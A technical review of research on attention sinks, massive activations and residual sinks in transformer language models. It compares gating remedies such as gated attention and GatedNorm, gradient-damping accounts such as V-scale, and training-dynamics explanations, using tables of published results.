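The idea of replacing outliers with a gate comes from research on low-precision arithmetic. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found that more than 97% of the outliers in two late layers of BERT occurred at delimiter tokens. Certain heads gave these tokens nearly all their attention, but the tokens' value vectors were small, so the heads added almost nothing to the residual stream. Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that heads use this pattern to leave a token unchanged. Softmax can give a token zero weight only if its score is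 infinitely lower than another token's, so training keeps enlarging the outliers that produce the scores.

One of their remedies, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off the ends:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, clipping sets every attention weight below about 0.029 to zero. In BERT-base, this reduced the largest activation from 735 to 20 and improved perplexity from 4.49 to 4.41. With $\gamma = -0.003$, the largest activation was still 688. The training texts had at most 128 tokens, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of 0.008. Setting $\gamma = -0.03$ turns all these weights into zeros, so the head can output zero without a sink, while $\gamma = -0.003$ leaves them above zero. This could explain the difference, although clipping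 also blocks the gradient that Bondarenko and colleagues blame for the growth of outliers.

Their other remedy was gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the current token's vector. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants in much larger models. Their best one is

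$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(W_\theta\,\tilde h_i)$$

where $\tilde h_i$ is the normalised stream vector of the current token, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate can have a separate value for each channel (coordinate) of a head's output or one value for the whole head. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the per-channel gate reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761.

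### Static and input-dependent gates

The most informative comparison comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who varied what determines the gate in their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Gate depends on | Separate gate for each | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current state | Channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current state | Head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
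| Current state | Token only | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Nothing (constant) | Channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (constant) | Head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Nothing (constant) | Neither | 44.3% | 1,797 | 10.2 |
| Position | Not stated | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token embedding | Not stated | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

Attention sinks nearly vanish only when the gate is computed from the current state and is separate for each head or channel. Constant gates and gates that depend on position leave the sink ratio at 41% to 44%. A gate computed from the token's embedding, which does not depend on the preceding text, lowers it to 31%, as does a gate computed from the current state but shared by all heads.

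Through softmax, a sink can scale a head's output by a factor of $1-a$, which differs between heads and depends on the query, which the head computes from the current state. The gates that displace sinks also have both properties, and gates that lack either one leave most of the sinks in place. This is good evidence that attention sinks perform gating, because a constant gate would have been enough if they only rescaled each head by a fixed amount.

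Qiu, Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern. They measured the average share of attention on the first token rather than a sink ratio, and averaged the largest activation over layers:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Average of layer maxima | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Per channel | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Per channel, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
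| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Constant | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Per channel, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The limited gate in the last row has the same weights and input as the full per-channel gate, but it can't reduce a head's output by more than half. With this gate, sinks stay almost as strong as in the model without a gate. A gate must therefore be able to nearly switch a head off to replace a sink, as expected if sinks serve to nearly switch heads off.

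Gating the value vectors mostly eliminates massive activations but leaves an attention sink, with the first token still receiving 29.7% of the attention. The gate depends on the token being attended to, not on the query token, so it can't switch a head off for one query and on for another. But it can shrink the sink token's value vector, which is one of the things a massive activation does. Qiu, Wang and colleagues write that this gate does not reduce attention to the first token, although that attention falls by about a third in their own results.

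Together with the results for learned keys and values, these results suggest that massive activations supply a constant, which attention sinks use to scale each head's output according to the input. A learned constant can replace the massive activations, but replacing the scaling requires a gate that depends on the input.

### Gating after RMSNorm

GatedNorm, from Qiu, Huang and colleagues, applies the same approach to the residual-sink route by placing a gate after every normalisation step:

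$$y = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h), \qquad y' = y \odot \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)$$

$W_{\text{down}}$ reduces the vector to as few as 16 numbers, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands these into one gate value per dimension. The two matrices add 3.7 million parameters to the 2-billion-parameter model, or about 0.2% (the paper reports 2%). Qiu, Huang and colleagues made the feed-forward blocks slightly narrower to keep the total constant.

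| Model before adding GatedNorm | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention with gates | 2,800 → 430 | 1.957 → 1.951 |
| Linear attention | 510 → 110 | 1.933 → 1.929 |
| Hybrid attention with gates | 1,100 → 780 | 1.921 → 1.918 |

The linear-attention result is the easiest to interpret because that model has no softmax, so softmax sinks cannot explain the change. The largest activation measures residual sinks only indirectly, but heat maps of the 24.6-billion-parameter model also show the stripe in dimension 304 fading with GatedNorm.

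A simpler version of GatedNorm has only one gate value per token, so it scales all dimensions equally, much as a residual sink does. It reduced residual sinks about as much as the full version, but left the loss close to the baseline. A gate therefore seems able to replace the scaling that a residual sink provides, but the lower loss with full GatedNorm probably comes from adjusting dimensions separately, which a residual sink cannot do.

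Qiu, Huang and colleagues do not compare GatedNorm with a static gate, but the norm weight in every RMSNorm model already acts as one in the same place. Residual sinks still form in these models, so a fixed multiplier after normalisation isn't a complete substitute for them. By analogy with the attention gates, this hints that residual sinks also perform gating.

However, even a constant residual sink preserves some of the differences in size between tokens, which a norm weight can't do, because the sink acts like a constant added inside the divisor. The missing control experiment is to train a model whose RMSNorm has such a constant as a learned parameter, just as GPT-OSS has a learned term in its softmax denominator. If residual sinks disappeared in that model, there would be little reason to think that they perform gating.

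GatedNorm's success is slight evidence against this alternative. Its gate is computed from the normalised vector, which, without the sink, contains no information about how large the other coordinates were before normalisation. GatedNorm therefore can't preserve those differences in size, yet residual sinks still shrink in models that use it.

Gating also recovers most of the performance that Qiu, Huang and colleagues lost by replacing RMSNorm with DyT. Gated attention lowers the loss from 2.216 to 2.041, and adding a second gate after each DyT layer (gated DyT) lowers it to 1.969. This is 0.005 higher than the loss of the ordinary RMSNorm model without gates and 0.018 higher than that of the model with GatedNorm. The second gate lets dimensions affect one another again, as they do under RMSNorm. But the gated models also trained best at a learning rate of 0.002, four times that of plain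 DyT, so part of the recovery may come from faster training.

### Larger models and 4-bit arithmetic

Qiu, Huang and colleagues also tested both substitutes in two mixture-of-experts models with gated attention. They trained the smaller one, with 7.4 billion parameters, on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its average score on 11 tests rose from 41.73 to 42.85 with PreAffine and to 43.11 with GatedNorm. They trained the larger one, with 24.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens and also ran it with weights and activations stored in 4 bits. SmoothQuant, in the last column, rescales dimensions to shift some of the activations' wide range into the weights.

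| 24.6-billion-parameter model | 16-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit with SmoothQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| With PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| With GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

Even in 4-bit form, the GatedNorm model scores higher than the 16-bit baseline, but its advantage is uneven across tests. Its MATH score rises by 8.8 points, and without that test the average 16-bit gain would be 1.4 points instead of 2.1.

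PreAffine roughly halves the largest activation in this model, but the model loses more accuracy when run in 4-bit arithmetic. A smaller peak in the residual stream therefore doesn't by itself make a model easier to compress. Qiu, Huang and colleagues explain that PreAffine only moves the outliers, while GatedNorm smooths activations throughout the network.

### Other effects of adding a gate

The disappearance of outliers does not by itself prove that the gate has replaced their function, because a gate also changes a model in other ways. For example, it adds parameters, though extra capacity seems a poor explanation for the results. In the 15-billion-parameter model, Qiu, Wang and colleagues found that adding query heads with 201 million parameters lowered perplexity only to 5.953, whereas adding per-head gates with 1.6 million parameters lowered it to 5.792. The gate limited to between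 0.5 and 1 is an even better control for the sinks themselves, since it has exactly as many parameters as the gate that removes them.

A gate also makes attention more expressive by adding a nonlinearity between the value and output matrices, which are otherwise two consecutive linear steps. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute the better performance mainly to this nonlinearity and to the gate often being close to zero. The limited gate achieves nearly half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity but barely changes the sinks, so much of a gate's benefit does not come from replacing them.

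Another of their variants, which applies RMSNorm to each head's output, supports the same conclusion. It lowered perplexity to 5.847, even though the normalisation makes scaling by a sink much less effective. In the earlier example of a head that gives 90% of its attention to a sink, the other tokens' contribution falls to 0.10 of its full size. If the sink's small value vector is at right angles to that contribution, normalising the output raises the contribution to 0.49 of its full size. They do not report whether this model still has sinks.

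The effect on optimisation is harder to rule out. A constant gate multiplies each channel by the same number for every input, and the output matrix could absorb that number. The gate adds nothing to what the model can compute, so its effects must come from a change in training or from random variation between runs. Qiu, Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute the benefit of their constant gate to nonlinearity as well. Their constant gate still more than halved the average of the layer maxima, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues' constant gates halved the largest activation. A smaller peak is therefore weak evidence that a gate has replaced an outlier. The evidence from sinks is stronger, because constant gates reduce sinks much less than gates that depend on the current state do.

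State-reading gates also make training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate to 0.008 raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without gates, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with them. Sinks also depend on training settings. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the learning rate of their ungated model to a quarter, the sink ratio fell to 18.6%, but the model predicted text much worse. Their per-channel and per-head gates removed the sinks without making predictions much worse, so poor training can't explain why the gated models lack sinks.

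Sinks can apparently also disappear without any gate or loss of performance. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model to predict only tokens at positions 1,024 to 4,096, its sink ratio fell to 13.0% and its perplexity stayed at 10.1. They interpret this as evidence that sinks help with short-range prediction. However, they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and the model had never been trained to predict tokens at those positions, so its heads might still use sinks later in a text. Its largest activation was 38,470, ten times the baseline, which is hard to explain if massive activations serve only to create sinks and the sinks have really gone.

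Su and colleagues provide a check on these alternatives by changing the gates in different parts of their hybrid models. Adding gates to the full-attention layers greatly reduced the massive activations, though small peaks remained. Removing the existing gates from the more numerous linear-attention layers enlarged the activations only moderately. If gates suppressed outliers just by adding capacity or stabilising training, removing them from the linear-attention layers should have had a larger effect. Gates instead seem to matter most where softmax would otherwise do the scaling.

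However, a gate isn't an exact replacement for a sink. A sink's share of attention depends on how many other tokens there are. In the example with a sink score of 9.1 and 1,000 other tokens with scores of 0, the sink scales the head's output to 0.10. With 4,000 such tokens, it scales the output to 0.31, so it suppresses the head much less. A gate doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens, which may help to explain why Qiu, Wang and colleagues' gated model handles long texts better. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, models with and without gates scored 79.77 and 79.50 at 32,000 tokens, the length they were trained for. After a change to the position encoding extended both to 128,000 tokens, they scored 58.82 and 31.65 at that length. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest instead that sinks adapt poorly to the new position encoding.

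### Substitutes in released models

Both kinds of attention substitute now appear in open-weight models. GPT-OSS uses learned sink terms, and Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use input-dependent gates. In Qwen3.5, one gated full-attention layer follows every three linear-attention layers.

Residual sinks survive in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next. This is expected if outliers are tied to particular routes, because the substitutes in both models act on attention and do not give the model a new way to rescale the inputs to its blocks. The evidence that residual sinks control scale therefore depends mainly on GatedNorm, which only one group has tested.

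## Evidence from gradients and the course of training

A constant gate can't change what a model is able to compute, yet in the gating experiments it roughly halved the largest activation. The size of a massive activation therefore probably depends on how training proceeds, as well as on its function in the finished model. In a pre-norm model, each block receives a normalised copy of the stream, so the raw length of a token's vector has little direct effect on the block's output. Chen, Lin and Yao propose a rival account that builds on the role of training, in which massive activations matter mainly during training because they damp the training signals that collect at an attention sink.

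### How gradients collect at a sink

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Backpropagation computes these gradients by working backward from the loss through the network, multiplying at each step by the rate at which that step's output changes with its input.

In the forward pass, a head's output at token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. If the value vector $v_j$ changes slightly, $o_i$ changes by $a_{ij}$ times as much. The loss $\ell$ depends on $v_j$ through the outputs at token $j$ and all later tokens, so their contributions add up:

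$$\nabla_{v_j}\ell = \sum_{i \ge j} a_{ij}\,\nabla_{o_i}\ell, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_V\ell = A^{\top}\,\nabla_O\ell$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of attention weights, with one row for each attending token. The rows of $V$ are the value vectors, and the rows of $O$ are the head's outputs. The forward pass combines values along a row of $A$, whose weights sum to 1. The backward pass combines gradients down a column, whose weights can sum to as much as the number of tokens.

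Chen, Lin and Yao call the resulting concentration a gradient sink. Its strength depends on how closely the gradients from different tokens align. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a shared part $\mu$ and an unrelated random part with mean squared length $\sigma^2$. The expected squared length of the gradient at the sink is then $M^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + S\sigma^2$, where $M$ is the sum of the column's weights and $S$ is the sum of their squares. If 1,000 later tokens each give the sink half their attention, $M$ is 500 and $S$ is 250. Gradients of length 1 then add up to a length of 500 if they are identical and about 16 if they are unrelated. By comparison, a token that receives half the attention of only one later token gets a gradient of length 0.5.

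Keys collect gradients in a similar way:

$$\nabla_{k_j}\ell = \sum_{i\ge j} a_{ij}\,\langle\nabla_{o_i}\ell,\; v_j-o_i\rangle\,\frac{q_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

A token's query affects only that token's own row of attention weights, so it receives no gradient through other tokens' rows. The first token can attend only to itself whatever its query is, so its query gradient is exactly zero.

### How RMSNorm damps the returning gradient

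The gradient at a value vector next passes back through the value matrix and then through RMSNorm. Changing one coordinate of the stream vector $h$ changes the corresponding normalised coordinate directly, and changes all of them slightly through the divisor. Writing $\rho$ for $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ and leaving out the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the two effects are

$$\frac{\partial \tilde h_k}{\partial h_m} = \frac{g_k}{\rho}\left(\delta_{km} - \frac{h_k h_m}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)$$

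where $g_k$ is the norm weight and $\delta_{km}$ is 1 if $k=m$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient that RMSNorm passes back is therefore

$$\nabla_h\ell = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(I - \frac{hh^{\top}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right)D\,\nabla_{\tilde h}\ell$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of norm weights. The bracket removes the part of the gradient that points along $h$, because making $h$ longer doesn't change the output. It can never lengthen a vector, which gives the bound

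$$\lVert\nabla_h\ell\rVert \le \frac{\max_k |g_k|}{\rho}\,\lVert\nabla_{\tilde h}\ell\rVert$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations give the first token a root-mean-square size of about 46. If an ordinary token's size is 0.3, as assumed earlier, RMSNorm passes back about 150 times less of the gradient at the first token than at the ordinary one. This reduction could offset even a strong gradient sink.

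A massive activation can protect only weights that come before the RMSNorm, such as those in earlier blocks that write to the first token's vector. The gradient for the value matrix itself depends on $\nabla_{v_j}\ell$ before RMSNorm has reduced it.

The bound also doesn't explain why training would produce a large vector, because gradient descent lowers the loss and does not directly favor smaller gradients. One possible explanation is that the returned gradient is at right angles to $h$, and a step of length $s$ at right angles to a vector of length $L$ lengthens it to $\sqrt{L^2+s^2}$. Strong gradients would then lengthen the vector until it was long enough to weaken them. Chen, Lin and Yao do not test this explanation, and it is only approximate because training changes the weights instead of moving $h$ directly.

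### Measured gradient sinks

Chen, Lin and Yao measured gradients at the normalised input to each attention block. They divided the length of the first token's gradient by the average length for the next 31 tokens. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100, in models they trained and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. For the four released models, they computed gradients on 512 texts of 2,048 tokens after training had finished, so these gradients may differ from those during training.

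The ratio may also be smaller within a single text, because the gradients at each position were summed across the whole batch before their lengths were measured. If the first token's gradients agree from text to text and those of later tokens do not, summing over 512 texts multiplies the length of the first token's gradient by 512 and the lengths of the others by only about 23. The ratio in one text could then be up to 23 times smaller than reported.

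As the formulas imply, the excess gradient at the first token comes from keys and especially from values. When the gradient passes back through an attention block, one copy continues unchanged along the residual stream, while the other goes through the block and its RMSNorm, and the two then add up. At the first token, the block greatly amplifies the gradient and RMSNorm greatly reduces it again, so the total usually changes little in length. Feed-forward blocks show much less amplification specific to the first token, so the concentration originates in attention.

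RMSNorm's derivative reduces gradients more at longer vectors, whatever made them long. The stronger reduction therefore does not show that vectors grow long in order to reduce gradients.

### V-scale and its backward-only control

If massive activations grow in response to gradient sinks, another way of damping the gradients should make them smaller. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which shortens small value vectors before the head combines them:

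$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

$C$ starts at the typical squared length of a value vector in an untrained model, and each head learns its own adjustment. V-scale leaves queries and keys alone, so it doesn't directly change attention weights. It acts mostly on sinks because their value vectors are short:

| Length of $v$, relative to $\sqrt C$ | Factor on the value vector | Factor on gradients at right angles to $v$ | Factor on gradients along $v$ |
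|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

V-scale changes the forward pass as well as the gradients. A massive activation helps to keep the sink's value vector small, and V-scale does this directly, so the forward change alone could explain smaller outliers in a V-scale model. To isolate the effect of the gradients, the backward-only control uses the original value vectors in the forward pass but multiplies the gradients by the factors in the table, with $C$ fixed.

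The experiments used Llama-style models trained on web text at three sizes, from 101 million parameters and 10.5 billion tokens to 1.04 billion parameters and 26.2 billion tokens. The V-scale models had the same data and training settings as their baselines. The backward-only control was the middle size, with 304 million parameters, and was trained on 21 billion tokens.

In the middle-sized model, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's residual-stream vector became much shorter, but attention sinks remained strong and even strengthened slightly in several layers. Output at the first token fell most in the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale does not alter. The largest model behaved the same way. The backward-only control shortened the first token's vector about as much as full V-scale did and kept substantial sinks. These measurements concern the length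 of whole vectors, which a massive activation dominates, rather than the size of individual coordinates.

The control is strong evidence that gradients through the value vectors contribute to the growth of massive activations, but weaker evidence about why. The outlier may grow because strong gradients lengthen the vector, or because the gradients train the model to make the sink constant and nearly empty. In the second case, unwanted content in the sink's value vector worsens predictions at other tokens, and the model learns to remove it, perhaps by means of a massive activation. The model can learn this only through the gradient at that vector. Damping the gradient therefore weakens both effects, and the control can't distinguish them.

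Losing most of the massive activation did little harm. The 1-billion-parameter V-scale model had a WikiText perplexity of 22.83, compared with 22.84 for the baseline, and its average accuracy on ten tests was 52.23%, compared with 51.62%. It scored 71.64% at finding one of several labelled facts in a 2,048-token text, while the baseline scored 65.04%. Results on a harder version with a single fact were mixed after compression to 4-bit weights. When all activations in a layer had to share one fixed 8-bit range, the baseline's score on the several-facts test fell to 2.76% and the V-scale model's to 56.04%, evidently because the first token's feed-forward activations widened that range less in the V-scale model.

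### Toy models and the role of the optimiser

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) studied how attention sinks grow in transformers small enough to analyse. They trained the models on random sequences from a vocabulary of 64 characters. Each character usually depends only on the one before it, but after any of three trigger characters, the next character copies the one that preceded the trigger. A one-layer model learns to use its attention head for copying and its feed-forward block for everything else. At a trigger, the head attends to the preceding character, and at other characters it attends to the start marker, whose value vector is small.

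This is a clear case of gating through softmax. Guo and colleagues found something similar in a larger model, Llama 2 7B, where one head is active on code from GitHub but mostly attends to the first token on Wikipedia text.

The toy model reaches nearly optimal predictions within about 1,000 steps, but its sink keeps growing. In a simplified version of the model, Guo and colleagues prove that a small, constant value vector at the start marker makes the sink's attention score $\alpha$ grow, and that a large $\alpha$ makes the value vector shrink towards a constant. The remaining benefit is proportional to $e^{-2\alpha}$. If $d\alpha/dt \propto e^{-2\alpha}$, then $\alpha$ grows as $\tfrac12\log t$, so it increases by only about 1.15 between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

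The simplified model can also reach the lowest possible loss with a small score, if the start marker's value vector cancels the other tokens' contributions. The loss therefore doesn't require a strong sink, which arises from the path that training takes. The same may apply to massive activations in larger models, which would explain why several modified designs don't need them.

Toy models developed exceptionally long residual-stream vectors only when they had at least three layers, used softmax attention and were trained with Adam. Replacing softmax with ReLU, which doesn't force the attention weights to sum to one, removed both the long vectors and the sinks. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent (SGD) removed the long vectors but apparently not the sinks.

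The SGD result is hard to explain with the gradient account. The formula for gradient sinks doesn't depend on the optimiser, so a sink should still concentrate gradients under SGD. Damping them might even be more useful under SGD, whose steps are proportional to the gradient, than under Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. At least in these toy models, a gradient sink is not enough to produce a massive activation.

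### Growth against weight decay

The bound for RMSNorm gives a size large enough to keep gradients below a chosen level, but it does not penalise larger activations, so it does not explain why they stop growing. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) propose that weight decay limits the growth by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step.

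Let $w$ be the size of the weights that write the outlier, and assume that the outlier's size $m$ is proportional to $w$. If the push to grow weakens as the outlier grows, in proportion to $1/w$, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\left(\frac{c}{w} - \lambda w\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay and $c$ a constant. While $w$ is small, decay hardly matters and $w$ grows as $\sqrt t$. Growth stops when $w^2 = c/\lambda$, so the peak is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$.

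McClendon and colleagues tested the model on a transformer with 51 million parameters, using four values of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4. The peak came earlier with stronger decay, and its height scaled with an exponent between −0.51 and −0.57. They had used this exponent to choose the $1/w$ form, so it doesn't confirm the form independently. The writer weights grew as $\sqrt t$ before the peak, which is better evidence for the form.

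They also continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. Over 8,000 steps at a constant learning rate, the median activation at the sink token kept rising without weight decay and fell by 11% with it. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling, so this experiment is direct evidence about overall scale but less direct evidence about massive activations.

The push for the writer weights to grow seems to depend on the optimiser, as in the toy models. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients push these weights to grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, far below the model's decay strength of 0.01. AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) rescales the gradients, so a small but consistent gradient can produce a sizeable update. After this rescaling, the push exceeds the decay for the large dimensions but not for randomly chosen ones.

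Weight decay opposes growth in the model of McClendon and colleagues, despite the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth" in the paper's subtitle. The model therefore agrees with the result of Sun, Canziani and colleagues that removing weight decay raises the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275. This difference does not require a large change in the weights. A SwiGLU block multiplies the effects of three weight matrices, so making each about a third smaller would be enough to reduce the activation from the higher value to the lower one.

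The decline after the peak has a different cause, which remains unknown. In the 51-million-parameter model, the writer weights grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. By these figures, the outlier fell from about 45 to 37, and both values are well below the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation. McClendon and colleagues count the largest activation at the sink token as massive regardless of its absolute size, so their controlled experiments may not apply to outliers in the thousands.

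### Learning rate and length of training

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied other training settings in their 7-billion-parameter model:

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate × ¼ | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate × ½ | 10.7 | 31.8% | 2,251 |
| Learning rate × 2 | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
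| Learning rate × 4 | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate not lowered during training | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The balance model explains part of this pattern. The learning rate multiplies both growth and decay, so it should change when the outlier peaks but not its height. Models with low learning rates might finish training before the peak, and the model with the highest rate might be past it. However, the balance model fits the results only loosely. Doubling the learning rate and doubling the number of tokens both double the total exposure to weight decay, but doubling the learning rate left the largest activation almost unchanged, while doubling the tokens halved it.

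In the longer run, the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% while the largest activation halved. More sinks should concentrate more gradient at the first token, unless the gradients became smaller as the model improved. Training without weight decay produced fewer sinks and an outlier three times as large. Outlier size therefore isn't a simple measure of how much damping the model's sinks require.

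### Training only on late positions

The context-length experiment is a harder test. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed which positions in a text count towards the loss:

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
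| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

If massive activations grow in response to the gradients that attention sinks receive, they should be smaller when there are fewer sinks. When the loss was restricted to positions 1,024 to 5,120, the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 8.0%, but the largest activation rose elevenfold. This contradicts the gradient account if the sink ratio accurately reflects how much attention the first token receives during training.

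The 64-token test texts cover only positions that this model never learned to predict, so they could miss sinks later in a text. If they do, the first token would still collect gradients from thousands of tokens, undetected by the sink ratio. Measuring the gradients and the first token's total attention on full-length texts would show whether this happens.

Even hidden sinks wouldn't obviously explain an elevenfold increase, because the loss covers about as many positions as in the baseline, so the number of gradients that could collect isn't much larger. The model trained on positions 2,048 to 4,096 also makes the results harder to interpret. It has the lowest sink ratio but a much smaller outlier than the other models trained only on late positions. Its loss covers only half as many positions as the baseline's, and its higher perplexity suggests that it learned less.

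The measurement problem does not affect the first three rows, because those models have similar sink ratios and did learn to predict early tokens. In a longer text, more tokens can contribute to the gradient at the first one, yet the largest activation falls from 5,411 to 3,818 as the context grows from 256 to 4,096 tokens. This is only mild evidence against the gradient account. A batch of short texts contains more first tokens, so their total gradient may stay about the same.

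### Whether forward scaling and gradient damping compete

Forward scaling and gradient damping both come from the division in the normalization layer. If outliers make up a combined share $r$ of the token vector's norm, they enlarge the divisor by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. This shrinks the token's other content and the returning gradients perpendicular to the vector by the same factor. A massive activation always has both effects, so they compete only as explanations of why training produces it.

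Several architectural results fit both explanations. Under DyT, a large coordinate can neither shrink other coordinates nor damp their gradients. In hybrid models, outliers peak just before full-attention layers, where they could prepare the sink's key or damp the gradients those layers send back. The design that normalises only queries and keys is more informative because its value gradients return to the stream without passing through an input RMSNorm, so a massive activation couldn't damp them. The model kept its sinks and predicted text about as well as the baseline, so successful training doesn't seem to require this damping, although the design's output normalisation may also have limited gradients.

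An experiment by McClendon and colleagues suggests that the size of the sink token's vector matters in training, apart from its direction. At a checkpoint where activations were already declining, they either doubled the largest one or enlarged the top 16 together, raising the token's root-mean-square size by the same amount in both cases. By their measure of distortion, the first change turned the vector 11 times as much as the second. Within 300 steps, training removed 73% of the excess size in the first case and 71% in the second. A block's output depends only on the direction of the vector it receives, so if the recovery were driven only by the vector's function in the forward pass, the two cases would probably have differed more.

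Their direct test of gradient damping is less convincing. They removed large dimensions one at a time and multiplied the gradient at the sink token by the token's root-mean-square size. If the gradient is inversely proportional to size, this product should stay at 1.00 relative to the intact model. Removing the largest activation gave 0.94, which they take as support. But the removal changed the size by only about 5%. If the size fell and the gradient didn't change, the product would be about 0.95. The result therefore fits an unchanged gradient at least as well as the predicted increase.

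Late in training, one of the two effects can also strengthen while the other weakens. In Pythia-410M, the three largest dimensions accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ fell from 0.67 to 0.10, so the next block's input became much closer to constant. Over the same period, the token's total size peaked and then declined, and this decline weakens its absolute damping of gradients. This suggests that damping alone doesn't explain the late concentration, although weight decay could have eroded the smaller dimensions without any benefit to the model.

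An experiment could separate the two explanations by using the ordinary RMSNorm in the forward pass but dividing the first token's gradients by a typical token's size in the backward pass. Massive activations would still shrink the token's content but would no longer damp its gradients. If the massive activations still grew as usual, damping could not be why they grow.

The gradient account covers only the token that carries a massive activation. A residual sink also damps gradients, but at nearly every token, so it can't act selectively on the token where gradients collect. In the earlier example, with an outlier of 38.5 and a background of size 1, it damps them by a factor of 0.76. None of these training studies tracked residual sinks, so it is unknown how they grow or whether weight decay limits them too.
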